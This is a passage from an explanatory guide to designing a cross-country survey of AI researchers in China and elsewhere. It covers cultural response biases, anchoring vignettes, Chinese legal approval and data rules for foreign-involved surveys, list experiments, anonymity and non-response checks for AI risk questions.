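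Organizers also have to keep track of what each percentage refers to. A discussion of *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* describes a question that asked experts what share of the panel would say that a "rapid" scenario best matched the state of AI in 2030. The average answer was 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, first reported this as the scenario's probability and corrected it after criticism. The two are different, because an expert who is sure that 23% of the panel will choose a scenario doesn't expect it to be the majority view. Organizers could easily make the same mistake with a question about what share of Chinese researchers believe in an intelligence explosion.

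### Culture and probability judgment

Psychologists have found differences between Chinese and American judgments that could affect forecasts. J. Frank Yates and colleagues compared university students in China, Japan and the United States in *Probability Judgment Accuracy* (1989). In the usual design for such studies, people choose one of two answers to a general-knowledge question and say how likely they are to be right, from 50% to 100%. Their overconfidence is

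average stated confidence − share of correct answers

Someone who is 80% sure on average and right 65% of the time is overconfident by 15 percentage points. In studies that measure this gap, Chinese participants tend to be more overconfident than Americans, while Japanese participants do not. In a 1998 study, Yates's team found a similar pattern when students in Taiwan, Japan and the United States learned to diagnose fictional diseases. One suggested explanation is that Chinese participants think of fewer reasons why their first answer might be wrong.

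If this carried over to AI forecasts, it would mostly affect their spread. An overconfident person puts the 10% and 90% dates too close together, but overconfidence doesn't necessarily make the 50% date earlier or later. Analysts could check by dividing the number of years until each person's 90% date by the number until their 10% date. The ratio is 6.7 for respondent A, and a much lower typical ratio in China would suggest greater confidence there. In the fixed-years framing, more answers near 0% and 100% would suggest the same.

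*Culture, Change, and Prediction* (Ji, Nisbett and Su, 2001) compared how Chinese and American students expect things to change. The students read short scenarios and judged, for example, how likely two children who fight at kindergarten are to become lovers one day. They also looked at graphs of trends and predicted what would happen next. The Chinese students expected more change from the starting situation and were more likely to think that a trend would slow down or reverse. Ji, Zhang and Guo (2008) reported a similar pattern in decisions about buying and selling shares, including among people with investing experience.

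This finding is a poor explanation for the regional gap in HLMI forecasts. If AI researchers educated in China expect fast progress to slow down, they should forecast HLMI later than Americans do, but in the ESPAI they forecast it sooner. People who expect change could also find HLMI more likely, since it is itself a great change. Because the finding could fit either result, it doesn't help much until it is tested on these researchers. Adding one or two neutral trend graphs to the end of the questionnaire would show whether researchers who expect reversals also give later dates for HLMI.

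None of these studies tested AI researchers. The participants were mostly students, and the tasks had little to do with forecasting a technology decades ahead. People who work with probabilities every day may well differ less by country than students do, or not at all.

### Midpoints and agreement

A response style is a habit of using a rating scale in a certain way, whatever the question. *Response Style and Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Rating Scales* (Chen, Lee and Stevenson, 1995) analyzed 57 seven-point scales completed by 944 high-school students in Japan, 1,357 in Taiwan, 687 in Canada and 2,174 in the United States. The Japanese and Taiwanese students chose the midpoint more often than the North Americans did, and the Americans chose the ends of the scale most often. But the differences were small and seldom changed how the countries' average answers compared.

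The ESPAI's question on safety research has a tempting midpoint, "about the same as it is now". Suppose 70% of researchers in China and elsewhere want more safety research, but one in seven of the Chinese researchers who want more chooses the midpoint out of habit. The survey would then show 60% wanting more in China and 70% elsewhere. Shares like these may be more sensitive to the habit than averages are, because a small move from "more" to "about the same" removes a person from the share but changes an average only slightly.

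Language could have a similar effect. Harzing (2006) compared students in 26 countries and found that they chose middle answers more often on an English questionnaire than on one in their native language. English questionnaires could therefore make researchers in China look more moderate than they are.

The evidence on agreement is less clear. Hamamura, Heine and Paulhus (2008) found that people of East Asian background were more likely than those of European background to agree with both a statement and its opposite. They may see some truth in both rather than be answering carelessly. So someone who agrees with one statement in an opinion survey doesn't necessarily reject its opposite.

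To measure the habit of agreeing, the organizers can show half the respondents a statement and the other half its opposite. Suppose 60% of one half agree that developers should slow down work on capabilities, and 55% of the other half agree that they should not. The two shares add up to 115%. Apart from sampling error, the extra 15 points must come from people who would agree with both statements. Doing this in each country would show whether respondents in one of them are more likely to agree regardless of what the statement says.

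### Concrete outcomes and trade-offs

Where possible, it is better to avoid the problem by asking about outcomes instead of having people choose adjectives. When the ESPAI asked how much "concern" a scenario deserved, people could answer "extreme" because they thought it likely, because they thought it would be terrible, or both. Grace and colleagues concede that they can't tell these reasons apart from their results. Asking about probability and severity separately can distinguish them.

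Trade-offs help with agreement, because someone who has to take money from another purpose reveals more about their priorities.

| Vague question | More comparable question |
|---|---|
| How concerned are you about AI-enabled cyberattacks? | How likely is an AI-enabled cyberattack to cut off power to at least 10 million people for a week before 2035? |
| Is loss of control a serious risk? | How likely is it that, before 2050, an AI system that people are trying to shut down will keep operating and cause at least 10,000 deaths? |
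| Do you agree that AI safety research is important? | Divide 100 units of public AI funding between improving capabilities, reducing risks and developing applications. |
| How worrying is each of these risks? | Which of these four risks should governments work on first, and which last? |

These questions also have drawbacks. Someone's probability for a specific disaster is weak evidence of their overall view of AI. How respondents divide funding depends on what each country already spends, so the organizers should tell everyone to assume current spending is zero. People with low confidence in public funding may express that in their answers instead of their views on AI. The survey should keep the ESPAI's original questions for comparison and add a few concrete ones after them.

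### Testing measurement equivalence

Measurement equivalence is the condition that a question measures the same thing, on the same scale, in each group. To test it, researchers need several questions about one attitude. The usual model is

yᵢⱼ = τⱼ + λⱼηᵢ + eᵢⱼ

where yᵢⱼ is person i's answer to question j and ηᵢ is the person's underlying concern about AI. The number λⱼ is how strongly the answer rises with concern, τⱼ is the question's starting level, and eᵢⱼ is everything else.

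Analysts first test whether the same questions group together in both countries, then whether each λⱼ is the same. If it is, they can compare how concern relates to, say, seniority. To compare average concern, they also need each τⱼ to be the same. If people in one country rate themselves 0.4 points lower on one question at every level of concern, an average based on that question will make them look less concerned when they aren't.

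With four or five questions, analysts can usually spot such a fault in one of them by comparing it with the others. The ESPAI mostly uses a single question for each attitude, so analysts can't run the test on it. A more serious limit is that the method can't detect a habit that shifts every answer by a similar amount. If everyone in China chose one step lower on all five questions out of habit, analysts would mistake this for lower concern. Detecting the habit requires a reference point that doesn't depend on the respondent's own opinion.

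### King's study of China and Mexico

Anchoring vignettes provide such a point. They are short descriptions of imaginary people, whom every respondent rates on the same scale they use to rate themselves. Gary King, Christopher Murray, Joshua Salomon and Ajay Tandon introduced the method in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (2004).

Their main example used World Health Organization surveys of several hundred people each in China and Mexico. Respondents rated how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them, from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". The Chinese respondents reported more say than the Mexicans. This was odd, because Mexicans had recently voted out a party that had ruled for some seventy years, while people in China couldn't vote their government out.

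Respondents also rated five people who lacked clean drinking water. From most to least say, they were:

- a woman whose neighbors support an opposition candidate who has promised to fix the problem and looks set to win;
- a woman who is collecting signatures with her neighbors for a petition to the political parties;
- a woman who thinks voting for the opposition is futile because the government is certain to win;
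- a man whose local leaders could help but have put industrial development first;
- a man who can't vote, thinks nobody in government cares, and suffers in silence.

King and colleagues then replaced each person's self-rating with its rank among that person's ratings of the five. This reversed the result, and the Mexicans came out as having more say than the Chinese. About 40% of Chinese respondents had rated themselves below the man who suffers in silence. The Chinese had evidently applied a lower standard for what counts as "some say".

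The correction depends on two assumptions. Response consistency means that people use the scale the same way for themselves and for the people described. Vignette equivalence means that everyone understands each description as showing the same amount of political influence. The second is doubtful in this example, since a description of an opposition candidate who is about to win may mean something different to someone who has never seen a contested national election. King and colleagues also tried the method on eyesight, which an eye chart can measure independently, but there is no comparable measure for political influence or concern about AI.

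### Vignettes for concern about AI

For AI researchers, the rating question could be "How concerned are you that AI will cause a catastrophe?", with five answers from "not at all" to "extremely". Here is a draft set of vignettes:

> **Li** thinks the chance that AI will kill a million people this century is below 1 in 10,000. Li never considers the possibility when choosing research projects.  
> **Chen** thinks the chance is about 1 in 100. Chen sometimes reads about the subject but has not changed any research plans because of it.  
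> **Zhang** thinks the chance is about 1 in 10. Zhang spends one day a week on research meant to prevent such a disaster.  
> **Wang** thinks the chance is about 1 in 2. Wang has given up other research to work full-time on preventing it.

After reading each description, respondents answer "How concerned is this person?" on the same five-point scale. English versions could use common English surnames. The descriptions mention the person's beliefs and working habits but not their opinions on policy, because someone who supports a pause might seem brave in one country and ordinary in another.

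Suppose two researchers both call themselves "moderately" concerned:

| Person rated | Researcher in Beijing | Researcher in California |
|---|---|---|
| Li | Not at all | Not at all |
| Chen | Slightly | Moderately |
| Zhang | Moderately | Very |
| Wang | Very | Extremely |
| Self | Moderately | Moderately |

The researcher in Beijing is about as concerned as Zhang, and the one in California is about as concerned as Chen. Four vignettes give nine possible positions, from 1 (below Li) to 9 (above Wang). The Beijing researcher therefore scores 6 and the Californian 4, although their original answers were identical.

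Some people will rate Chen as more concerned than Zhang, or give several vignettes the same rating. If many do so in the pilot, the descriptions are unclear. The working habits could also make the ratings harder to interpret, because a researcher in China may be unable to spend a day a week on safety even if they want to. Testing a version with only the probabilities would show whether the habits affect the ratings.

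The probabilities in the vignettes could influence respondents' own forecasts, as the examples in Karger's study did, so the vignettes should come after all questions about the probability of catastrophe. Four vignettes would probably take about two minutes, which is a lot for a 12-minute questionnaire. King and colleagues' statistical model needs vignette ratings from only some respondents, so it could be enough to show the vignettes to a random third in each country.

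## Reaching researchers lawfully and getting candid answers

Chinese law requires government approval for opinion surveys with foreign involvement, so a foreign team can't just email the questionnaire to researchers in China. Respondents may also have reasons not to answer frankly, and the steps that make a survey lawful affect what they are willing to write.

### Approval for surveys with foreign involvement

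The main rules are in the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Measures for the Administration of Foreign-related Investigation* (2004), which officials still apply. Chongqing's statistics bureau based its June 2025 licensing rules on the Measures and the Statistics Law. JETRO, Japan's trade promotion agency, still listed the law's September 2024 amendment as the latest in March 2026.

The Measures define a "social survey" as any collection of information about society, other than market research, through questionnaires, interviews, observation or other means. A questionnaire on researchers' opinions almost certainly qualifies. It needs approval if a foreign organization or individual commissions it, funds it, works on it or receives its data or results. Foreign individuals and organizations, including organizations' registered offices in China, may not carry out the survey themselves.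 They must work through a Chinese agency licensed for foreign-related surveys, which must obtain the approval.

The Measures don't mention people in China filling in questionnaires on foreign websites. AI Impacts has emailed surveys to conference authors worldwide, including in China, since 2016. But the ban on foreigners surveying "in China" most naturally covers anyone who answers there, and a survey aimed at China would attract more attention than a global one. The organizers should assume they need approval unless a Chinese lawyer tells them otherwise.

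"Foreign" here means outside China's customs territory, so Hong Kong counts as foreign. The official application form lists organizations from Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan among the types of outside sponsor. A Hong Kong university therefore can't serve as the domestic partner, but the organizers can survey researchers in Hong Kong or California without this approval.

The agency has to submit the questionnaire, its contract with the foreign partner, and a plan covering the survey's purpose, respondents, timing and method. If the sponsor is an individual, the agency must also give their nationality and employer on the form. According to the National Bureau of Statistics' specification for these approvals, the bureau charges nothing and decides within 20 working days, which it can extend by ten. The bureau handles every survey that covers more than one province. A survey limited to Beijing would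 need only the city's approval but would miss the companies in Hangzhou and Shenzhen.

Officials can refuse a project that might endanger national security, undermine social stability or harm the public interest, among other grounds. CECC's *Statistics Bureau Explains Regulation of Surveys Involving Foreigners* (2004) reports that officials described the rules' aims in similar terms at a press conference when the rules came out. These grounds are so vague that nobody can be sure in advance which questions will pass.

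Penalties for unapproved surveys have grown. The 2004 Measures set a fine of 500 to 1,000 yuan for a noncommercial survey. The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Regulations for the Implementation of the Statistics Law* (2017) allow a fine of up to 2 million yuan (about 280,000 US dollars), even if the survey earned nothing.

The best-known case is Mintz Group, an American corporate investigations firm. In March 2023 the authorities closed its Beijing office and detained five local employees (CNN, 2023). The city's statistics bureau later accused the firm of carrying out 37 unapproved surveys between March 2019 and July 2022. The bureau confiscated 5.34 million yuan of income and fined the firm the same amount (Insurance Journal, 2023). That was the smallest fine the 2017 regulations allow for an income that large. The authorities did not release the employees until March 2025 (Michigan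 Public, 2025).

Mintz did commercial work, and the published notice gave no details of the violation (AP's *China fines US research firm $1.5 million in crackdown on information-gathering* (2023)). The case is weak evidence of how officials would treat an academic survey. But it shows that they enforce the rule and that local staff can suffer much more than the foreign firm's owners.

### How approval changes the survey

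Once officials approve a project, the agency needs their permission for any change to it, including changes prompted by a pilot. Interviews to test the wording also count as a social survey if they take place in China with foreign involvement. The organizers could therefore test the Chinese version on researchers abroad first, then apply for approval of a small pilot in China, and allow another 20 to 30 working days to get the revised questionnaire approved.

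The survey team should submit every randomized version together, including both forecasting framings, both languages and the vignettes. If they want to invite 500 people first and then decide how many more to invite, the plan should include the decision rule and the maximum number.

The agency must also explain the survey's purpose to respondents and may not mislead them. To limit non-response bias, a Chinese survey can keep its invitation general ("a survey of researchers about the future of AI"), as in 2016, and explain the purpose on the first page, if the approving officials accept that. The organizers should count how many people leave at that page.

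The same page must display the license number, the approving authority and the approval number, and state that participation is voluntary, so every respondent will know that a government office has seen the questions. This may reassure people who wonder whether they are allowed to take part, but it could also make respondents more careful about anything political. The organizers can't measure the effect by hiding the approval number from a random half of the respondents in China, because the law requires them to show it to everyone there.

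The law also limits confidentiality. The Measures require the agency to protect respondents' privacy, but officials can fine it for refusing an inspection or withholding relevant materials. Although the agency can promise not to publish names, it can't honestly promise that no official will ever see the answers, so the safest data are those that don't identify anyone.

### Personal data and national security

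The Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, covers names, email addresses and any answers that could be linked to an identifiable person. It also applies to organizations abroad that analyze the behavior of people in China, which probably includes a foreign survey team. These organizations must appoint a representative in China.

The organizers may use email addresses that researchers have published, within reasonable limits, unless the person objects. To send identifiable answers abroad, they generally need a second consent, separate from the agreement to take part. To get it, they must name the recipient and explain what it will do with the data.

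China's internet regulator relaxed its rules on exporting personal data in March 2024. Before then, most organizations exporting such data had to pass a government security assessment, obtain a certificate or file a standard contract with the regulator. The 2024 provisions exempt most organizations that export the data of fewer than 100,000 people in a calendar year, as long as none of it is sensitive. A survey of 385 people is far below that limit, though a Chinese university would have to count its other exports toward it.

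Sensitive data has no such exemption, even when it concerns only one person. The law's examples of sensitive data include religious beliefs, health and bank accounts but not political opinions. However, its general definition covers any information whose leak could easily endanger a person's safety or dignity. A named researcher's opinion of the government might well meet that definition, so leaving out political questions would also simplify the data export.

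Truly anonymous answers aren't personal information under this law. The 2024 provisions also exempt data from academic cooperation that contain neither personal information nor "important data", meaning data that could affect national security or the economy if leaked.

The revised Counter-Espionage Law, in force since July 2023, creates a different risk. It extended the definition of espionage beyond state secrets and intelligence to other documents and data "related to national security and interests", without defining these precisely. AP reports that this left companies unsure what they were allowed to do. A guess about when HLMI will arrive is far from the usual meaning of espionage, but details of a laboratory's chips, unreleased models or military customers are not far from it. The questionnaire should not ask for such details, and it should have few free-text boxes, where respondents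 might volunteer them.

Some researchers may hesitate to have any contact with foreigners. In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid traveling to the United States, partly for fear they would reveal confidential information. *The Information* reported that some DeepSeek employees couldn't travel freely because their employer held their passports. These reports relied largely on unnamed sources and concerned travel, not questionnaires. Still, engineers under such restrictions could reasonably suspect that they need permission to answer a foreign survey. Employers' rules differ and can change quickly, so the Chinese partner should check them shortly before the survey launches.

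### Who should run the survey

| | Foreign team alone | Joint study | Chinese team alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey approval | Not allowed for respondents in mainland China | Possible through a licensed agency | Apparently not needed if no foreigner funds it, works on it or receives its data |
| Personal data | Chinese law probably applies abroad too | Chinese partner can remove identifying details before sharing | Data can stay in China |
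| Control over questions | Complete | Shared, and subject to official approval | Left to the Chinese team |
| Main risk to respondents | Taking part in an unauthorized foreign survey | An inspection of the agency's files | Colleagues or officials seeing the answers |

A joint study is best for comparing countries. The foreign team can run the same questionnaire outside mainland China while the licensed agency runs it inside. The agency could be a company or, if it meets the conditions, a university's survey center. To qualify for a license, it must have done at least three survey projects or earned at least 300,000 yuan from surveys in the year before it applies, so a professor who has never run surveys can't get a license for a single project.

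The partners should agree in advance which questions they won't give up. If officials demand that they cut the question on safety research, for example, the comparison may no longer be worth the risk. The organizers could then survey Chinese-educated researchers abroad and leave the mainland to an independent Chinese team. If that team promised in advance to give foreigners the data, its survey would fall under the Measures too.

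### Channels, platforms and payment

Email is the best way to invite people from a list of authors. The organizers know whom they invited, so they can calculate a response rate, and each person gets one invitation. However, employers may be able to read messages sent to university and company addresses, and spam filters may remove mass mailings from abroad.

| Channel | Best use | Main weakness |
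|---|---|---|
| Personal email | Invitations and reminders for a random sample | Spam filters; employers may see it |
| Direct WeChat message | A second way to reach people already in the sample | Requires a contact; accounts are tied to real identities |
| WeChat group | Recruiting people for test interviews | Nobody knows who saw the link |
| Society mailing list | A random sample drawn from the membership | Members may connect the survey with the society's leaders |
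| Conference booth | Interviews about the wording | Colleagues can see who stops |

Organizers can send a direct message to a person they have already selected, unlike a link in a WeChat group, which the 2021 survey used. But if a mutual acquaintance sends the message, the recipient may feel obliged to answer or worry that the acquaintance will see the reply. The agency could avoid this by sending a short message itself, referring to the original email.

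Surveying researchers at conference booths abroad would miss those who can't travel because their Chinese employer won't let them or they can't get a visa. Those who do attend might also avoid some questions at a foreign organization's booth that they would answer at home.

The choice of survey software affects access and trust. Google Forms is blocked in mainland China, so using it would favor people who have a VPN or similar tool. The organizers should test other foreign platforms on several Chinese networks. Chinese services such as Wenjuanxing (问卷星) work well on phones and inside WeChat, but their operators store the answers in China, must cooperate with the authorities, and might remove a questionnaire they consider political.

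A foreign survey platform might reassure people who worry about their own government but alarm those who worry about foreign contacts. Nobody knows which group is larger among AI researchers, so interviewers should ask about both worries. One compromise is a simple form on the Chinese university's server that has no advertising trackers and doesn't record IP addresses.

Paying respondents can undo anonymity, because a transfer through a bank or WeChat (as in the 2024 student survey) identifies the recipient. It is safer to send people who finish the questionnaire to a separate form, not linked to their answers, where they can request or decline a gift code. The Chinese agency should pay, rather than the foreign sponsor, because the Measures forbid surveys that could involve "buying" state secrets or intelligence, and a foreign payment to an employee of a state laboratory could look bad even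 when the questions are harmless.

Payment may not be necessary. To test this, the organizers could offer it to a random half of the first 500 people they invite. A test of this size would probably detect only a large effect, such as a response rate of 19% instead of 10%. If it detects no effect, avoiding the extra risk of payment is probably worth losing a few answers.

### What the sponsor's name can do

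A sponsor's name can change who answers. Suppose 60% of researchers want more safety research. If a well-known foreign safety organization sends the invitation, perhaps 12% of them reply but only 8% of the others do. The share among respondents would then be

(0.60 × 0.12) / (0.60 × 0.12 + 0.40 × 0.08) = 69%

The survey would overstate support by nine points even if everyone answered honestly.

Respondents' beliefs about who commissioned a survey can also affect their answers. Tannenberg (2022) compared over 228,000 respondents in 37 African countries by who they thought had commissioned the survey. In the more autocratic countries, those who named the government gave more favorable answers about trust and approval than those who named an independent institute. The more democratic countries showed no such pattern. These beliefs weren't randomly assigned, so the two groups may have differed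 in other ways. Still, an official approval number could lead Chinese respondents to think the government commissioned the survey.

The organizers can vary the order in which they name the real partners, but they can't hide or invent a sponsor, because the agency may not mislead people or act in another organization's name. Half the invitations could name the Chinese university first and half the foreign one. The software could then randomize the order again at the top of the questionnaire. Comparing answers under the two headings, among people who received the same invitation, would show whether the order changes what people say. Any difference between the two invitations among people who saw the same heading would mostly reflect who chose to answer.

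Each test, like the comparison of the Chinese and English versions, could miss a difference smaller than about 14 points. The partners should therefore also choose names that attract little attention. Two university computer science departments are probably better than a government ministry and a group that campaigns for a pause.

### Which questions are sensitive

Sensitivity bias is misreporting because a truthful answer seems risky or unwelcome. In *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (2020), Blair, Coppock and Moor give four conditions for it. Respondents must have some person or group in mind, think this audience could learn their answer, believe it prefers a particular answer, and expect bad consequences for giving another. Respondents have little reason to lie if any of these conditions is missing.

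A researcher in China might answer with the government, an employer, colleagues or the foreign sponsor in mind, and these audiences may prefer different answers. The table gives a provisional ranking from least to most sensitive, for interviewers to test.

| Topic | Likely pressure in China | How to handle it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical forecasts | Little, apart from loyalty to an employer's public position | Ask directly |
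| Extinction risk | Fear of seeming alarmist to colleagues, or unconcerned to a safety-minded sponsor | Ask directly; let people skip |
| Priority for safety research | Toward "more", because the leadership has called for measures against loss of control | Ask directly; add the question about dividing funds |
| Rivalry with the United States | Toward the official position and national pride | Ask about scientific cooperation, not about which country should win |
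| Surveillance | Strong if the question seems to be about China | Ask about a technical safeguard, or leave it out |
| Military use | Strong, with possible legal danger for people who do such work | Ask at most about a general principle; never about the respondent's work |
| Trust in government | Very strong, and the official audience is obvious | Leave it out |

Pressure can make researchers look more or less worried about AI than they are. A researcher may privately think safety research gets too much money but now has a reason to say the opposite. Asking whether developers should slow down creates pressure to look less worried, because the government opposes slowing down.

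Officials might see the 2023 ESPAI item on "authoritarian rulers" as an accusation and refuse the whole project, and respondents might wonder what the project was really about. The organizers should drop the item in China and put it at the end of the questionnaire elsewhere, so that the questions before it are the same in every country.

Researchers outside China are also under pressure. An employee of an American AI company may not want to contradict the chief executive, and a Chinese citizen in the United States may worry about both governments. If everyone overstates support for safety research by five points, the comparison between countries is still accurate, but if respondents in China overstate it by eight points and those elsewhere by five, the comparison is off by three points. The organizers should therefore worry mainly about questions that are much more sensitive in one country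 than in another.

### How much people in China hide

The evidence on sensitivity bias in China comes mostly from political questions and is mixed. *Self-Censorship of Regime Support in Authoritarian States* (Robinson and Tannenberg, 2019) found that support for the regime in an online survey was 24.5 to 26.5 percentage points higher with direct questions than with list experiments, which conceal each person's answer. *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (Carter, Carter and Schick, 2024) found more than 90% support for the Communist Party with direct questions, but only 50% to 70% with list experiments.

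Nicholson and Huang (2023), in *Making the List*, argue that list experiments can exaggerate this kind of gap. People may skim a longer list or lose count, which lowers the estimate for any added statement, including a harmless one. After accounting for this, Nicholson and Huang found little evidence that Chinese respondents overstate their political trust.

For example, suppose 90% of people agree with a harmless statement when an interviewer asks directly, but a list experiment puts the share at 75%. Nobody had a reason to lie, so the method must have lowered the estimate by 15 points. If the same method shows a 25-point gap for trust in government, perhaps only 10 points are due to concealment.

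Carter and colleagues argue that some frightened people may lie even in a list experiment, so true support could be lower than 50% to 70%. The two errors push the estimate in opposite directions, so the size of the bias remains uncertain even for the most political questions.

Blair, Coppock and Moor combined list experiments from 30 years and many countries. They found that sensitivity bias was typically below ten percentage points, and close to zero on some subjects. Forecasts of HLMI threaten nobody in power, so their bias is probably near the low end. It would be a mistake to subtract 25 points from Chinese researchers' answers on AI safety because other people hide their opinions of the Communist Party.

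### How a list experiment works

In a list experiment, people report how many statements they agree with, but not which ones. A random half of the respondents might see these four:

- I reviewed a conference paper this year.
- I write most of my code in C++.
- I prefer to work late at night.
- I studied physics before computer science.

Half of the respondents see four statements, and the other half see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "The government should slow down the development of the most capable AI systems." If the first group agrees with 1.8 statements on average and the second with 2.1, the difference of 0.3 implies that 30% agree with the sensitive statement.

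This works only if the added statement doesn't change how people count the others. The harmless statements also need to include both common and rare ones, because anyone who agrees with all five statements or none reveals their opinion.

The price of this protection is precision. With 400 respondents and a true share near 50%, the standard error of a direct question is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 400) = 0.025

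or 2.5 percentage points. In the list experiment, each group has only 200 people, and the harmless statements add variation of their own. If the number of statements that people agree with has a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, the standard error is

√(1² / 200 + 1² / 200) = 0.10

or 10 points. The estimate of 30% would then have a 95% interval from about 10% to 50%. Getting the direct question's precision would take 16 times as many people, or 6,400.

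A direct question can therefore be closer to the truth even when some people lie. If b is the bias of the direct question and n the number of respondents, the list experiment has the smaller average squared error only when

4/n < b² + 0.25/n, which means n > 3.75/b²

| Bias of the direct question | Respondents needed before a list experiment is better |
|---|---|
| 25 points | 60 |
| 10 points | 375 |
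| 5 points | 1,500 |
| 2 points | 9,375 |

These numbers are too favorable to the list experiment because they assume no counting errors. With 400 respondents, a list experiment is worth using only if the direct question is wrong by about ten points or more, and Blair, Coppock and Moor found that errors that large are unusual.

Comparing countries is harder still. With 400 respondents in each of two countries, running a list experiment in each could reliably detect only a difference of about 40 points, compared with about 10 for direct questions. Adding a second list helps a little. The group that sees the short version of the first list sees the long version of the second, and vice versa, so everyone provides information about the sensitive statement. If the two lists are otherwise unrelated, the standard error falls from 10 points to about 7.

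List experiments also don't help with approval, because they hide only each respondent's answer, and officials will still read the sensitive statement in the application. Respondents may also find it strange to see a political statement next to one about C++ and wonder what the survey is for. A Chinese survey of this size should therefore include at most one list experiment, on a topic such as slowing down AI development, and ask a separate random group the same question directly.

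### Anonymity and leaving questions out

Anonymity is usually a better protection than a list experiment because it covers every question and doesn't widen the margin of error. But removing names isn't enough. Suppose there are 10,000 conference authors in China. If 10% are women, 10% work at state laboratories, 20% are senior and 2% work on a certain subfield, the expected number who fit all four descriptions is

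10,000 × 0.10 × 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.02 = 0.4

if the characteristics are unrelated. Anyone who does fit is probably the only one, and a colleague could easily recognize her in a published data file.

The questionnaire should therefore ask for broad categories, such as three kinds of employer and three career stages, and make gender optional. The organizers can publish tables in which every group has at least ten people, and keep individual answers from China out of the public file. This would be less open than the ESPAI, but other researchers could send their analysis code to the Chinese partner and receive only combined results.

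Personal survey links create a similar problem, because they connect each set of answers to an email address. One solution is to give each person a single-use code that identifies only their stratum, such as senior university researchers. The software checks that the code is valid and unused, records the stratum, and then deletes the code. The sender must not keep a record of who received which code. The organizers would still know the response rate in each stratum and could weight the results. But they would have to send reminders to everyone, including people who had already answered, and couldn't link answers to publication records.

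With codes like these, an inspector who takes both the answers and the invitation list can't match them. An employer might still monitor its own network or see a respondent's screen, so the first page should suggest using a personal device and say plainly what the organizers can't protect against.

Some questions could get a survey refused or make people doubt its purpose, even if the answers are anonymous. A question about trust in government is the clearest example. It would tell us little about AI, and respondents who are sure they are anonymous may still abandon a questionnaire that suddenly becomes political. Even one such question at the end could also cause trouble for the Chinese partner long after the foreign team has published its results.

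Military use is harder to leave out, because researchers' opinions on it matter a lot for AI policy. But someone who works on a classified project can't safely answer a question about military use, and the best-informed researchers would be the most likely to skip it or give the official position. The organizers could ask whether humans should always make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, since the Chinese and American governments both endorsed that principle in November 2024. Nearly everyone would probably agree, though, so another question about safety research may be a better use of the space.

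## Checking non-response and explaining a difference between countries

Most researchers invited to a survey don't answer it, so a difference between two countries could come from who replied in each. It could also come from education, workplace, who emigrates, or the questionnaire. Organizers can test for several of these causes, but only if they plan the tests before sending invitations.

### Who answered the ESPAI

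In 2016, people educated in Asia replied at about 91% of the average rate, judging by their shares among respondents and non-respondents. For 2023, Grace and colleagues looked up public data on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents:

| Group | Result in 2023 |
|---|---|
| People in Asia | 84% as likely to respond as average |
| People with at least 1,000 citations | 69% as likely to respond as average |
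| Women | 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents |
| People in industry | 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents |

Neither check gives a figure for China, and the 2023 figure for Asia is ambiguous. The paper applies it to "people in Asia", but AI Impacts applies it to people who did their undergraduate studies there. If the paper is right, the survey may underrepresent researchers who work in China but not those who studied there and now work in California.

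AI Impacts argues that an unbiased survey would find AI to be closer and riskier, since people educated in Asia expect HLMI sooner and gave a higher median probability of extinction. The effect on the date is small, though. People educated in Asia made up 39% of those who forecast HLMI in 2023. If they replied at 84% of the average rate, their true share would be about 46%. Given an 11-year gap between their forecasts and everyone else's, correcting their share would make the overall date less than a year earlier.

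Payment may have affected who replied. In a 2023 pilot, Grace and colleagues offered $50 to a random 5% of the people on their list and nothing to another 5%. The group offered payment responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team offered the reward to everyone. In some countries, however, recipients could only direct the money to charity. The paper doesn't name these countries, so it's unclear whether researchers in China had a weaker incentive to reply.

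None of these checks can detect differences of opinion between people with the same background. If researchers who want more AI safety research were twice as likely to reply as others with the same background, the survey would overstate support for it, even though respondents and non-respondents would match on region, gender, seniority and citations.

### The critics and AI Impacts' replies

Critics of the 2023 survey suspect an error of this kind. One argues, in a discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, that researchers who aren't worried about AI may not have opened the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* connects the survey with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that increasingly treats AI as an existential threat. These criticisms are a reason to look closely at who responded, but they don't show that the respondents were unrepresentative.

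AI Impacts replies that the invitation didn't mention risk, and that 95% of people who answered anything in 2023 finished the survey, so few can have quit because they objected to the questions. In 2022, only 73% finished. It adds that only about 10% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among respondents who had thought little or very little about the subject, the median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was still 5%. In 2022 the organizers also tried invitations with different logos, including that of MIRI, which campaigns on AI risk. All got response rates of 8% to 9% before reminders, though this was not a careful experiment.

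These replies make it unlikely that enthusiasts for AI safety produced the 5% median. They are weaker evidence that skeptics weren't underrepresented, because excluding concerned respondents from the analysis doesn't add anyone who ignored the email. In 2024 AI Impacts added a link for people to explain why they were declining. The invitation went to 19,874 addresses, according to Portfolio, but only 12 people gave a reason. Two of them wanted to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research, such as long-term risks drawing attention away from present problems.

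Another participant in the discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* estimates how large the error might be. The largest demographic differences in response were about 1.5-fold, so a measured 40% might really be 30% or 50%. This follows from

true odds = observed odds / k

where the odds are the share who hold a view divided by the share who don't, and k is how many times as likely people with that view are to respond. A share of 40% has odds of 0.67. Dividing by 1.5 gives 0.44, or 31%, and multiplying by 1.5 gives 1, or 50%. But the 1.5 is a guess about opinions based on differences between demographic groups, and the participant knew of no research that measured it directly.

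### What a result of 70% can mean

Suppose 21% of the invited researchers respond, as in 2016, and 70% of them want more safety research, as in 2023. The true share among everyone invited is

P = 0.21 × 0.70 + 0.79 × q

where q is the unknown share among non-respondents. If none of them agree, P is 15%, and if all of them do, it is 94%. If half agree, it is 54%. The usual margin of error for 385 responses, about 5 points either way, covers none of this uncertainty.

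The table shows how organizers could narrow the range, using invented results:

| Method | Invented result | Estimate of P |
|---|---|---|
| No further information | None | 15% to 94% |
| Follow-up, with no assumption about people who still don't answer | A random 200 non-respondents get two questions; 100 answer, and 55 of them want more safety research | 36% to 76% |
| Follow-up, assuming that the other 100 would answer similarly | The same | 58% |
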